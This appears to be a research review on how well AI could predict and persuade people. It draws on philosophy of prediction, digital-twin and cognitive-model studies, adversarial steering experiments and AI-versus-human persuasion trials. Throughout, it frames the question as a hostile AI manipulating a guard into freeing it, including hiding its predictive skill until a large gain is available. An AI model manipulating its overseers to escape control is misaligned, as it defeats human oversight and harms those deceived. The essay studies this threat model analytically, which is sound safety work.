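The economist Herbert Simon showed that a pollster can sometimes publish an exact forecast of a vote and still be right. Suppose a candidate would get 66 per cent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and every 10 points in a published forecast make 1 per cent of the electorate desert the candidate. A forecast of 66 would be too high, but a forecast of 60 would lower the candidate's vote by 6 points, to 60, and so come true. Scriven answers that the method fails if many voters switch sides at the point where a forecast shows the candidate winning, because there may then be no forecast that would come true.

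MacKay's central point still holds, since a person who reads a correct forecast of their own voluntary choice can still defy it. But he grants that if the brain follows fixed physical laws, an observer who kept the forecast secret could predict the choice accurately. A manipulative AI would have no reason to reveal its forecast to anyone.

Keeping the forecast secret would not be enough to defeat Scriven's argument, because his contrary person can work out the forecast without seeing it. The predictor must also have data or a method that the person doesn't know about. Scriven says that a predictor with a skill no one can explain is in the same position as one with secret data, and succeeds only until someone explains the skill. His example is an experienced doctor who can predict the course of an illness but can't explain how. A superintelligence would probably have plenty of such data and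 methods, since a guard can't repeat a calculation that no human understands.

Scriven also advises anyone who secretly acquires the ability to predict an opponent not to use it until a very large gain is available, because using the ability reveals it. A hostile AI that has never shown that it can predict its guards may therefore be unable to, or it may be waiting for such an opportunity.

### Quantum details that nobody can copy

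A predictor with unlimited computing power would still need to know the state of the person's brain. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) considers this the only serious obstacle. He dismisses arguments that a person could defy any prediction. If Alice wants to predict what Bob will do, she needs only slightly more computing power than he has, and she can seal her forecast in an envelope until he has acted. For Aaronson, the question is whether the laws of physics let her gather enough information about Bob without destroying him.

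Randomness would not protect Bob. Quantum mechanics can't predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but it gives exact odds. A persuader who knew that one message had a 30 per cent chance of getting a guard to open the door, and another a 2 per cent chance, would know enough to choose the first. Aaronson therefore looks for a stronger kind of uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, in which nobody can establish even the odds. For example, there are no agreed odds that humans will make contact with aliens within 500 years.

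The no-cloning theorem could make such uncertainty permanent. It states that no physical process can turn one particle in an unknown quantum state into two particles in that state. Measuring the particle reveals only a little about its state and destroys the rest of the information. A perfect scanner could therefore record the features of a brain that are large enough to measure without disturbing them, but not the finest details.

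Aaronson calls the unknowable states "freebits". For them to make human choices unpredictable, several things would have to be true:

- Some of the quantum states that reach a brain go back to the beginning of the universe without depending on anything that a predictor could have measured on the way. A photon from a laser would not qualify, because the predictor could measure the laser.
- Such a state can tip a neuron. For example, it might shift a few molecules near one of the channels that let sodium into the cell, so that the neuron fires when it otherwise would not have.
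- The brain amplifies that difference into a different decision fairly soon. Ten seconds would be fast enough, but a year would not.
- The state has no other large effects that would let a predictor work out what it was.

Aaronson claims only that all this is coherent and that science could show it to be false. He quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch as saying that nobody yet knew how much of the randomness in neurons comes from quantum effects and how much from ordinary molecular motion. Another neuroscientist, Haim Sompolinsky, doubted that such tiny fluctuations matter for thought but could not rule it out. Light left over from the early universe might meet the first condition, but it doesn't reach the bottom of a deep mine, and it would be strange if people lost their freedom by going down one.

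Even if every condition held, people would still be predictable in most things. Aaronson imagines a machine that predicts what people will order for dinner and which socks they will wear, but regularly gets their most important decisions wrong. He says that if human choices were not partly predictable, advertisers, salespeople, seducers and demagogues would have nothing to exploit. A crude program he wrote correctly guessed which of two keys people would press next about 70 per cent of the time.

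Betraying an employer or freeing an AI would be among a person's most important decisions, so his exception might cover the cases that matter most here. But a single photon can change a decision only if the brain is very close to deciding either way. It would make no difference to a guard who was far from freeing the AI, or to one whom a persuader had already firmly convinced.

### Weather, climate and processes without shortcuts

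Chaos can make a forecast fail even without quantum effects. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change the outcome. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more precisely then extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. A millionfold improvement extends it by about twenty. Greater intelligence helps little if the limit is how precisely the predictor can measure. *Voluntary Motion, Biological Computation, and Free Will* bases its account of free will on two central principles, one of which is that small causes can have large effects.

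But chaos still allows many useful forecasts. Ten years from now, July in London will almost certainly be warmer than January, even though nobody can predict the temperature at noon on a particular day. Aaronson imagines a supercomputer that has the best measurements physics allows and calculates a 23 per cent chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain date next year. Adding one butterfly might decide whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23 per cent, which already averages over a huge number of possible histories. Changing how often storms happen takes something much bigger, such as more carbon dioxide in the air.

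A persuader can raise the odds of an act without knowing who will do it or when. An AI that approaches thousands of strangers only has to know which message persuades more of them.

Aaronson thinks a single brain may be less stable than the climate. A neuron fires when its incoming signals pass a threshold, so a tiny change at a critical neuron might alter the odds of a decision, whereas a butterfly cannot alter the odds of a storm. One bad decision can also change the rest of someone's life. A single guard is therefore harder to forecast than a crowd. Even so, the habits, fears and loyalties that a person's friends know about are something like a climate. Aaronson considers it vanishingly unlikely, for example, that the head of General Motors will turn up to work naked tomorrow.

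A related claim is that thinking has no shortcuts. The computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out how it ends is to go through every step. Human deliberation may well be such a process. The time hierarchy theorem shows that some calculations cannot be done in significantly fewer than a certain number of steps. If a person's decision is like that, no formula can predict it in significantly fewer steps.

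A predictor does not need a formula if it can go through the same steps faster. A machine that reproduced someone's thinking at a million times its natural speed would get through ten minutes of deliberation in less than a thousandth of a second. It would have to know the brain's starting state and everything the person would see and hear in those ten minutes. It might also fail to reach that speed, because it would have to calculate the chemistry that simply happens in a brain. Imitating one neuron in full detail might take an enormous number of operations, which could use up the whole advantage in speed.

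Even if there is no shortcut to the exact result, there may also be shortcuts to approximate ones. Engineers can calculate the pressure of a gas from its temperature and density without tracking individual molecules. Similarly, a persuader may be able to predict whether a guard is more likely to respond to pity or to flattery, even if they can't predict the guard's exact reply.

### Minds too complex for mathematics

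People often give the complexity and subtlety of human affairs as a reason why there can be no predictive science of behaviour, as *Explaining the Unpredictable* notes. Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher, turned this thought into an argument against human-level AI in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). It has two premises:

1. Human intelligence is an ability of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system.
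2. Nobody can model such a system mathematically in a way that allows the model to run on a computer.

They conclude that no computer will ever equal human intelligence. If they are right, there will be no superintelligence. Their second premise also matters by itself because, if true, no machine could model a listener accurately.

The premise rests on how complex systems differ from the ones physicists describe best, such as the planets, which keep the same masses and obey the same law of gravity for centuries. A brain constantly takes in energy and information, rewires itself as it learns, and reacts to the same event differently in different settings. Its past behavior is therefore not a representative sample of its future behavior, and equations that fitted it last year may not fit it now.

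Critics accept much of this description but not the conclusion. A machine can do what a brain does without copying its methods, just as an aeroplane flies without flapping. It is also unclear how much of a neuron's chemistry a model would have to include, since much of it may not affect what the person thinks or does. Critics add that persuasion can't require a mathematical model of anybody's brain, because people persuade each other every day without one.

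Landgrebe and Smith could reply that people understand each other because they have the same kind of brain. Chatbots don't have human brains, yet they persuaded people more effectively than human experts did in the text conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied. The chatbots learned from what people write and how people respond, without being given equations for a nervous system. This shows that a machine can be persuasive without meeting the standard that Landgrebe and Smith consider impossible, though it doesn't show that a chatbot can model a listener accurately.

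Their description of complex systems is still a good reason to be cautious about forecasts. A model that has learned from people's past behaviour may fail in an unprecedented situation, such as a superintelligence asking a guard for its freedom. Records of how people respond to adverts and political arguments might be little help in predicting what the guard would do.

Scriven reached a similar but milder view. He thought psychology would turn out more like geology than like Newton's physics, with theories for the broad outlines and a great many facts that apply only locally. That kind of knowledge can still be powerful. Geologists can tell which cities should prepare for an earthquake even though they can't predict the day it will happen.

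### Unpredictable people are not always hard to persuade

Perfect prediction would help a persuader achieve as much as is possible with a given listener, but it would not increase what is possible. If a guard refuses every request to open the door, an AI with a flawless model of the guard could predict each refusal but could not find a message that works. A guard who decides by tossing a coin opens the door half the time, despite being as unpredictable as anyone could be.

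Scriven's contrary person, who always defies forecasts, shows that someone can be unpredictable and still very easy to control. If a guard like this can only open a door or keep it shut, and believes what the AI says about its forecasts, the AI can get the guard to open the door by falsely announcing that it expects the door to stay shut.

| Argument | What it could rule out | Protection from influence | Special to humans? |
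|---|---|---|---|
| Defiance (Scriven) | Forecasts the person can work out in time | None against hidden methods or false forecasts | No, a computer can do it |
| Freedom to reject a forecast (MacKay) | Binding forecasts shown to the person | None if the forecaster keeps quiet | No, it needs only a system that reacts to the forecast |
| Uncopyable quantum states (Aaronson) | Reliable odds for finely balanced choices | Little, unless the choice stays finely balanced | No, animal brains might qualify |
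| Chaos | Exact forecasts far ahead | Little, since a persuader can still shift the odds | No, weather is chaotic |
| No shortcuts | Forecasts by formula | None against rough rules that work | No, some computer programs have none |
| Complexity (Landgrebe and Smith) | Exact models of a mind | Some, in situations without precedent | No, economies are complex too |

Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, points out that it is not difficult to show that a device could do the opposite of any forecast revealed to it. The device can be very simple, such as a lamp wired to switch on when the forecast is "off" and off when the forecast is "on".

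Animals also use unpredictability to protect themselves. *The Predictably Unpredictable Operant* quotes a researcher who considers erratic escape one of the most widespread and successful defences against predators. Prey may run straight away from a distant predator and move erratically only when the predator gets close. Erratic movement works because a predator has to be in the right place at the right moment, whereas a persuader in a long conversation can adjust after every reply.

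Unpredictability protects people best against plans that depend on a long series of correct predictions. Even if an AI could predict each of ten people's reactions with 90 per cent accuracy, and its mistakes were independent, it would predict all ten correctly only about 35 per cent of the time.

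## Checking how well people can be modelled and steered in practice

It is easier to find out how predictable people are in practice than how predictable they are in principle. Researchers can hide some of what people said or did, have a model guess it, and count the correct guesses. The scores depend heavily on what the model has to guess and on whether it guesses about a group or one person.

### Lives, opinions and people who contradict themselves

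Life outcomes are very hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for when a child was 15, including school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job. They had data on more than 4,000 American families, with almost 13,000 variables covering the period from the child's birth to age nine.

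Predictions were scored by the share of the variation between families that they explained, so predicting the average for every family scores 0 and perfect predictions score 1. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes, hardly better than a simple formula with four variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the study's families to find out why, and think the reasons may apply broadly. One difficulty is that data ending at age nine can't include a death in the family or a new teacher at age twelve. This matters much more for an AI whose plan depends on years of somebody's life than for one that only needs to guess how a guard will answer its next message.

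People's opinions are easier to model. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 American adults by voice for about two hours each. In the latest version of the study, they gave the transcripts to the language model Claude Opus 5.5 and told it to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey as each person would. The survey covers politics, religion, family and trust in institutions.

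| Basis for the guess | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Chance | 35% |
| The sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographic profile | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other people's answers to these questions | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The interview improved accuracy a lot, while knowing someone's age, sex, race and politics hardly helped. Most of the gain from the interview remained when the researchers randomly deleted four-fifths of each transcript, which left accuracy at 67.1 per cent. A persuader might therefore learn much of what an interview can reveal from about 24 minutes of conversation.

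The last row of the table is below 100 per cent because people don't always give the same answer when asked again. The highest score a predictor could reach is somewhat above 79.5 per cent. Suppose someone gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten. Their answers on two occasions will match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor who knew their usual answer would be right 90 per cent of the time. Knowing more about the person's settled views could not remove the remaining 10 per cent of errors.

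Dividing a simulation's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers makes the simulation sound better than it is. An earlier version of this study became known for simulations that were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants themselves. The latest version reaches 92 per cent by the same measure (72.8 ÷ 79.5), but giving everybody the most common answer is enough to reach 75 per cent. The gap in accuracy between the most common answer and the person's own second answer is a more informative yardstick, and the interviews and surveys close about two-thirds of it.

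Participants also played five economic games, in which they decided, for example, how much money to share with or entrust to somebody else. Simulations that used both interviews and surveys predicted these choices no better than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 for the simulations and 0.28 for that assumption, while participants' own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act on them when incentives change. If so, a model with accurate information about a guard's opinions may still predict the guard's actions poorly.

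### Digital twins on unfamiliar questions

A digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one real person that answers on that person's behalf. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

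Accuracy here is 1 minus the gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, accuracy was 0.833. The twins averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for a model given only demographic information, 0.734 for a model given no information about the person, and 0.629 for random answers.

The twins were better at ranking people. Across participants, their answers correlated 0.20 with the real ones, compared with 0.15 for demographic profiles and 0.08 for the model without personal information. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in people's answers. Using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, made little difference, and the best set-up reached 0.23.

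These results look much worse than those of Park and colleagues, partly because the tasks differ. Park and colleagues' interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and gave a basis for inferring about four in ten more, whereas the twins had to predict reactions to new material. Park and colleagues also used a newer model. Like Peng and colleagues, they found that simulations with only demographic information resembled a generic person more than the real one, but simulations based on interviews and surveys resembled the real person more. Some of the twins' weaknesses may therefore be temporary. A persuader, though, faces the harder task, since it needs to know how someone will react to a message they have never seen.

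A model can also score highly by capturing what people have in common while missing how they differ. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports that the twins were 68 to 72 per cent accurate over 17 tasks. Each twin's pattern of answers across several questions matched that of its human counterpart well. But the twins were poor at predicting which people would give higher answers to a particular question. Most correlations were below 0.30, and for about half of the tasks the predictions were no better than chance. A twin can match one person's pattern of answers largely by reflecting preferences that nearly everybody shares, but picking out the one guard who would open the door requires predicting how people differ.

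The twins were also too rational. Zhang and Ma tested 16 effects that the human participants had shown, most of them well-known errors of judgement, and each model reproduced between 5 and 11 of them. In one scenario, about 45 per cent of people typically refuse a vaccine because they fear causing harm by acting, but five of the models put the refusal rate between 0.2 and 9.4 per cent. The twins mostly gave the correct answer, 54, when asked how many African countries there are after seeing a misleading number. A persuader that relied on such twins would underestimate some of the mistakes it might exploit. But the model that reproduced 11 effects was one of the newest, so this weakness may not last.

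Groups are easier to predict than individuals because individual quirks partly cancel out. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system that can run on a laptop and uses no interviews. It correctly predicted which of two groups would lean further in a given direction 84.3 per cent of the time, counting a prediction of no difference as half right. Its simulated opinion surveys would match the real ones if about 6 per cent of the simulated people changed their answers, though the system had trained on other questions from the same families of surveys.

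Predictions for groups still have large errors. The average answers of Peng and colleagues' digital twins differed significantly from the humans' on 105 of 164 outcomes, and were only about as accurate as the average answer of ten real people. In five experiments that Park and colleagues simulated, the predicted effects were larger where the real effects were larger, with a correlation of 0.92, but the typical prediction was about five times too big. If that holds for messages, a persuader could use simulation to choose the better of two messages for a crowd, but would greatly overestimate its effect.

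### Centaur and its critics

Psychologists have also tried to predict individual choices in laboratory tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built a model called Centaur by further training Llama, an open language model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices that about 60,000 people had made in 160 experiments. Many of the tasks involved gambling, learning from rewards or remembering things.

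The researchers tested Centaur by measuring how much probability it gave to the option a new person went on to choose. Its average score corresponds to about 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for established psychological models and 56 per cent for Llama without the extra training. Centaur also did better than the psychological models when the researchers changed the story around a familiar task from spaceships to magic carpets, or added a third option to a task with two. So what it had learned carries over to new situations, at least fairly similar ones.

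But Centaur is given a person's earlier choices before it predicts the next one, which can make the task much easier. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a game in which one option pays off 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, until the odds swap halfway through. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will usually be right, because people rarely switch. But if the same model plays the game by itself, it never adapts to the swap. Centaur had a milder version of this problem. It predicted people's choices well, but in some runs where it played by itself, it kept choosing the old option long after the swap.

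The two groups disagree about another task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur resembled humans in its total winnings and willingness to explore, but Namazova and colleagues found that it did not reproduce this effect. They probably disagree partly because they used different measures, since two players can win similar amounts while playing differently.

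In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested whether the model uses the instructions it receives. On four tasks where it had done especially well, they removed the instructions or replaced them with an order to choose the letter J every time. Centaur did worse, but still predicted people's real choices better than the psychological models. On two of the tasks, it did so even when it was given only the sequence of earlier choices. Liu and Ding conclude that it relies on superficial patterns, such as whether someone tends to repeat or alternate.

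*Not Even Wrong* (2025) adds that Centaur models behaviour without proposing any mechanism of thought. That would not matter to a persuader as long as the predictions held. Liu and Ding's findings are a more serious problem for a persuader, because someone's habit of alternating between two buttons does not show how they will respond to an argument. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's training data also contain little about how individuals differ. Digital twins that Peng and colleagues built on Centaur performed worse than twins built on a general-purpose model.

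### Steering without a forecast

Testing a million messages on a model of the listener is much less useful if the model is imperfect, because the message with the highest predicted effect often works less well than predicted. Suppose the true effects of messages follow a bell curve, and the model's predictions correlate 0.2 with them. The top-predicted message out of a million will be about as good, on average, as the best of three or four random messages tried on the real listener. With a correlation of 0.6, it would be about as good as the best of more than 300.

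The twins' correlation of 0.2 was for differences between people, so it may not apply to messages. But the calculation shows that better models could greatly help a persuader, and that when models are poor, a few real attempts can help as much as a huge amount of simulation.

Steering by feedback uses those attempts. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees without a model of the weather. It measures the temperature, switches the heating on or off, and measures again. A persuader can likewise appeal to fairness, notice that the listener is getting impatient, and talk about safety instead.

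Suppose a listener would give in to exactly one of five kinds of appeal, and the persuader has no idea which. A letter that makes one appeal works one time in five. In a conversation, the persuader can try all five and always succeeds if the listener stays. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the listener leaves after each failed appeal, the chance of success falls to about 55 per cent. If the listener always leaves after the first failure, a conversation is no better than a letter. If none of the five appeals would work, adjusting is useless, because feedback helps a persuader reach the limit of how far a given listener can be persuaded but does not raise that limit.

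To use feedback, a persuader therefore needs a listener who stays, a chance to try more than once, and a signal it can see. A thermostat measures the temperature it controls, but someone trying to persuade a guard to open a door sees only what the guard types. Politeness can look like agreement, and a guard who is privately close to giving in may write the same short replies as one who never will. An AI can see someone's opinion change during a conversation much more easily than it can see them become willing to do something drastic.

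A guard can remove each of these conditions by giving fixed replies that reveal little, limiting the number of messages so there are fewer attempts, or leaving the room. Companies that run popular apps usually face no such obstacles. They can see what people click on, their users come back every day, and they lose almost nothing when an attempt fails.

### A machine that learned to steer choices

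Some researchers have built machines to steer people on purpose. In the simplest experiment by Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, people repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right. A smiling or sad face told them whether the choice had earned a reward. A machine decided in advance which squares would pay on each turn, and tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not simply make the target pay more often. The researchers worked in three steps:

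1. They trained a neural network to predict human choices, using records of 484 people who had played without anyone trying to steer them.
2. They trained a second network, the adversary, by having it play against the first and rewarding it whenever the simulated person chose the target.
3. They set the adversary against 157 new people. It tracked each person's choices and adjusted the rewards as the game went on.

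People chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if they had no preference. The adversary misled them by controlling their evidence, mainly by assigning the other square's rewards to turns when they were unlikely to choose it, so they rarely saw those rewards. From what participants could see, the target did give more rewards, so it was sensible to prefer it.

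The adversary's success depended on the model of human behaviour as well as the feedback. The same adversary got simulated people to choose the target 76 per cent of the time, while an adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm got them to choose it only 58 per cent of the time.

In a second task, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. This adversary had no feedback about individuals and controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. People made 11.7 errors on average over 350 turns, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

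The third task was a game of trust, and it came closest to manipulation in ordinary life. In each of ten rounds, a person could give the machine some of 20 units of money. The experimenter tripled the amount given, and the machine decided how much to return. A machine trained to earn as much as possible began with generous repayments, cut them sharply once people trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. Swindlers have long used this strategy, but the machine learned it without being programmed to use it. It earned significantly more than a machine that made random repayments. Another machine, trained to make the two players' earnings more equal, also succeeded.

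Dezfouli called the implications "potentially quite staggering" in a news release from CSIRO (2021), the Australian science agency that led the research. That may be right about platforms that control what billions of people see and are rewarded for. George, Iyer and colleagues, in *Attractor Inversion*, are already trying to detect such steering, using much simpler models of how people respond to rewards. But people in the experiment with the squares had no reason to favour either side and lost little by choosing the target, whereas a guard who has resolved to keep a door shut starts with a strong preference. An AI behind a text terminal also doesn't control everything the guard experiences.

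### Faint changes to images

Stories about superintelligence sometimes involve an input that controls a person's mind directly, without giving them reasons. Image-recognition programs have a similar weakness. An attacker can change the pixels of a photograph very slightly and make a program confidently label an elephant as a clock, although people still see an elephant.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, tested whether such changes affect people. In one experiment, participants saw two almost identical versions of a photograph and had to say which looked more like, for example, a cat, even if the photograph showed something else. They could look for as long as they liked. The researchers had altered one version to make computers more likely to classify it as a cat. To the other version, they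 had added a mirror image of the same alteration, which has much less effect on computers.

People chose the version made for computers about 56 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the alteration had no effect on them. In two similar experiments, the averages were about 4 and 6 percentage points above chance. The effect is unlikely to be a fluke, because each experiment had nearly 400 participants and the effect grew with the size of the change.

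*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* had earlier reported that people's agreement with machines on such images was weak and varied a lot, and that it fell to almost nothing after controlling for details such as the choice of answers offered. Veerabadran and colleagues used subtler changes and pairs of nearly identical images, which make a small influence easier to detect. Both sets of results can be right if the influence is real but too weak to matter in ordinary viewing.

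Neither the games nor the images show that a sentence could control a person. The images shifted people's choices when they had to pick between two pictures they could barely tell apart, but nobody mistook an elephant for a clock. A small influence can change a choice that evenly balanced, but it would do almost nothing to someone with a strong reason to choose the other way.

Changes are also harder to hide in text than in photographs. An attacker can alter every pixel in a photograph by an amount too small to notice, but changing a word usually changes something the reader can see. The attacker can also calculate which changes will fool a program by using its inner workings. Nobody has that kind of access to a guard's brain, so the researchers had to hope that what fooled computers would also influence people.

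The most worrying finding in both studies is that real people shared, to a small extent, a weakness that researchers had found in a machine model. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that their kind of model may become inaccurate when an adversary pushes it into situations missing from its training data. The effect on people would then be smaller than the model predicts, as it was with the squares. A superintelligence would presumably have much better models, but these experiments cannot show how much more effectively it could steer people with them.

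### Whether it helps to know the listener

If people differ in what persuades them, a persuader should do better by fitting messages to the individual. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, tested this with 900 people. Each argued an assigned side of an issue, such as school uniforms, in writing for about ten minutes against another person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Some opponents, both human and AI, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

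When GPT-4 had this information, its odds of getting participants to agree with it more strongly were 81 per cent higher than those of a human without the information. When one of the two was more persuasive, it was GPT-4 about 64 per cent of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not significantly more or less persuasive than humans. The information did not detectably help humans, who if anything did slightly worse with it.

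The paper originally reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal information than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues withdrew that claim in September 2026 because of a calculation error (*Author Correction*, 2026). Personal information raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 49 per cent, but the plausible range runs from a 3 per cent fall to a 128 per cent rise. By the same conversion as before, the informed version would beat the uninformed one between 49 and 69 per cent of the time, so personalisation may have helped a lot or not at all.

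The 81 per cent figure compares GPT-4 given personal information with humans given none, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from personalisation. That requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the information. Salvi and colleagues describe earlier evidence on AI-written targeted messages as mixed, and a much larger experiment by Hackenburg's group, on 19 language models, found that personalisation added less than one percentage point.

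Personal information may have helped GPT-4 only a little because people differ less than advertisers suppose, so an argument that works on one person tends to work on others. Another possible reason is that GPT-4 knew too little about its opponents. It had six demographic facts, and in the study by Park and colleagues, a demographic profile predicted people's opinions hardly better than guessing the most common answer. An interview predicted them much better. An AI that had talked to someone every day for a year would know far more, so a small gain from six facts is weak evidence about what it could do with that knowledge.

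## Comparing AI systems with expert human persuaders

Experiments published by mid-2025 found chatbots and people about equally persuasive on average. In 2026, experiments with more skilful human opponents found AI clearly more persuasive.

### Earlier comparisons

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) searched for experiments up to May 2025 that directly compared AI and human persuasion. Seven studies met its strict criteria, with 17,422 participants and twelve comparisons. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a plausible range from 0.05 in favour of humans to 0.09 in favour of AI. With a lead of 0.02, a random person who heard from an AI would end up more persuaded than one who heard from a human about 50.6 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no difference.

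The studies' results varied by more than chance would explain. Some of the models were as old as GPT-3, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message of under 500 words, so the AI had no chance to answer objections. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that AI does relatively better in conversation. But that finding deserves little weight, because it came from fitting five factors to twelve data points, and the same calculation ranks GPT-3 above its successor GPT-4.

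One of the seven was the quiz experiment that Clark reported under the heading "Superpersuasion is here". Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* that participants chose the persuader's answer 67.5 per cent of the time when the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 59.9 per cent of the time when it was a human. Claude's lead was about 3 points when it argued for the right answer and 10 points when it argued for the wrong one, though most people still resisted its wrong answers. Claude became less persuasive over the ten questions, while the humans did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people noticed Claude was unreliable, but the human persuaders were told to mislead them just as often.

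The most famous study of this period, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), involved no human persuaders. People who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it with evidence tailored to each person. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent, and the effect remained two months later. This drop is relative, so someone who began at 80 on a 100-point scale would typically end at about 64.

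In 2026, *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which reports that a programming error had added stray rows to the paper's public data and that the analysis did not screen participants as the article described. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, with 2,044 believers in the main analyses and a reduction of still about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students have reproduced the result in two experiments of their own. The finding therefore looks sound, but it doesn't show whether a patient, well-informed human would have done as well.

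### Debaters, canvassers and tournament winners

Hackenburg and colleagues looked for stronger human opponents. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, using AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The first three experiments measured opinions about ten British policies, and the fourth asked for money. The human persuaders in the first and third experiments came from four groups:

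- 132 ordinary people from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for research. The best tenth earned a £10 bonus.
- 87 tournament winners. They were among the best of 1,154 people who had competed in four knockout rounds over three weeks.
- 56 elite debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition. Four were world champions. They had three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours for research, and they chose the policies they thought would be easiest to argue for.
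- 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who typically had about 10,000 conversations behind them. They earned £140 an hour and had a week to prepare.

The last three groups also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The effects below are in percentage points on the agreement scale.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
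| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

AI moved people by about 13 points. The elite debaters beat ordinary people by 3.6 points, and AI beat the debaters by a wider margin. Its lead appeared on all ten policies and was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups of listeners. It was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy, partly because people who already agree have less room to move. The share of initial opponents who came to support the policy was about 16.5 percentage points higher with AI than with the human persuaders on average.

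In 71 per cent of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the listener's values, or open questions and sympathetic listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and AI beat them by 6.0 points. This suggests that humans did not lose simply because they tried to match AI at reciting facts and neglected what people do well.

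The results justify calling these models superhuman at changing opinions in short text chats with willing strangers. They don't cover persuaders the listener knows and trusts, such as a friend or a family doctor. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the persuaders they recruited. The participants had volunteered for paid research, and people who would never agree to such a conversation may respond differently.

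The canvassers had to type, whereas fundraisers often work face to face. Speaking might have helped them, but earlier research that Hackenburg and colleagues cite gives little reason to expect a large gain. Political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than the same messages in text, and skilled, non-judgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

### How little the humans differed

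Human persuaders in the same group differed only slightly in persuasiveness, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 points. The highest estimate for any individual, one of the debaters, was 9.9 points, which was 4 points below the AI models in the same experiments.

This doesn't quite prove that no human in the study could match AI. In the first two experiments, persuaders averaged only about 8 to 25 conversations each, depending on their group. If the results of single conversations vary by 15 points around their average, an average of ten conversations is uncertain by almost 5 points. To avoid mistaking luck for talent, the researchers pulled each person's score towards the group's average. This could hide one brilliant persuader who had few conversations, but it could hardly hide a dozen, because they would have widened the spread of the whole group's scores.

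If ordinary human talent mattered a great deal in these chats, a few people should have stood out clearly. Nobody did, so AI probably didn't win by having much more of the same talent. An advantage that no human in the study could have had would better explain its lead.

### Holding AI to human speed

Speed is the most obvious possible explanation. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words in less than a second. The second experiment tested whether speed mattered by helping the humans and slowing down the AI.

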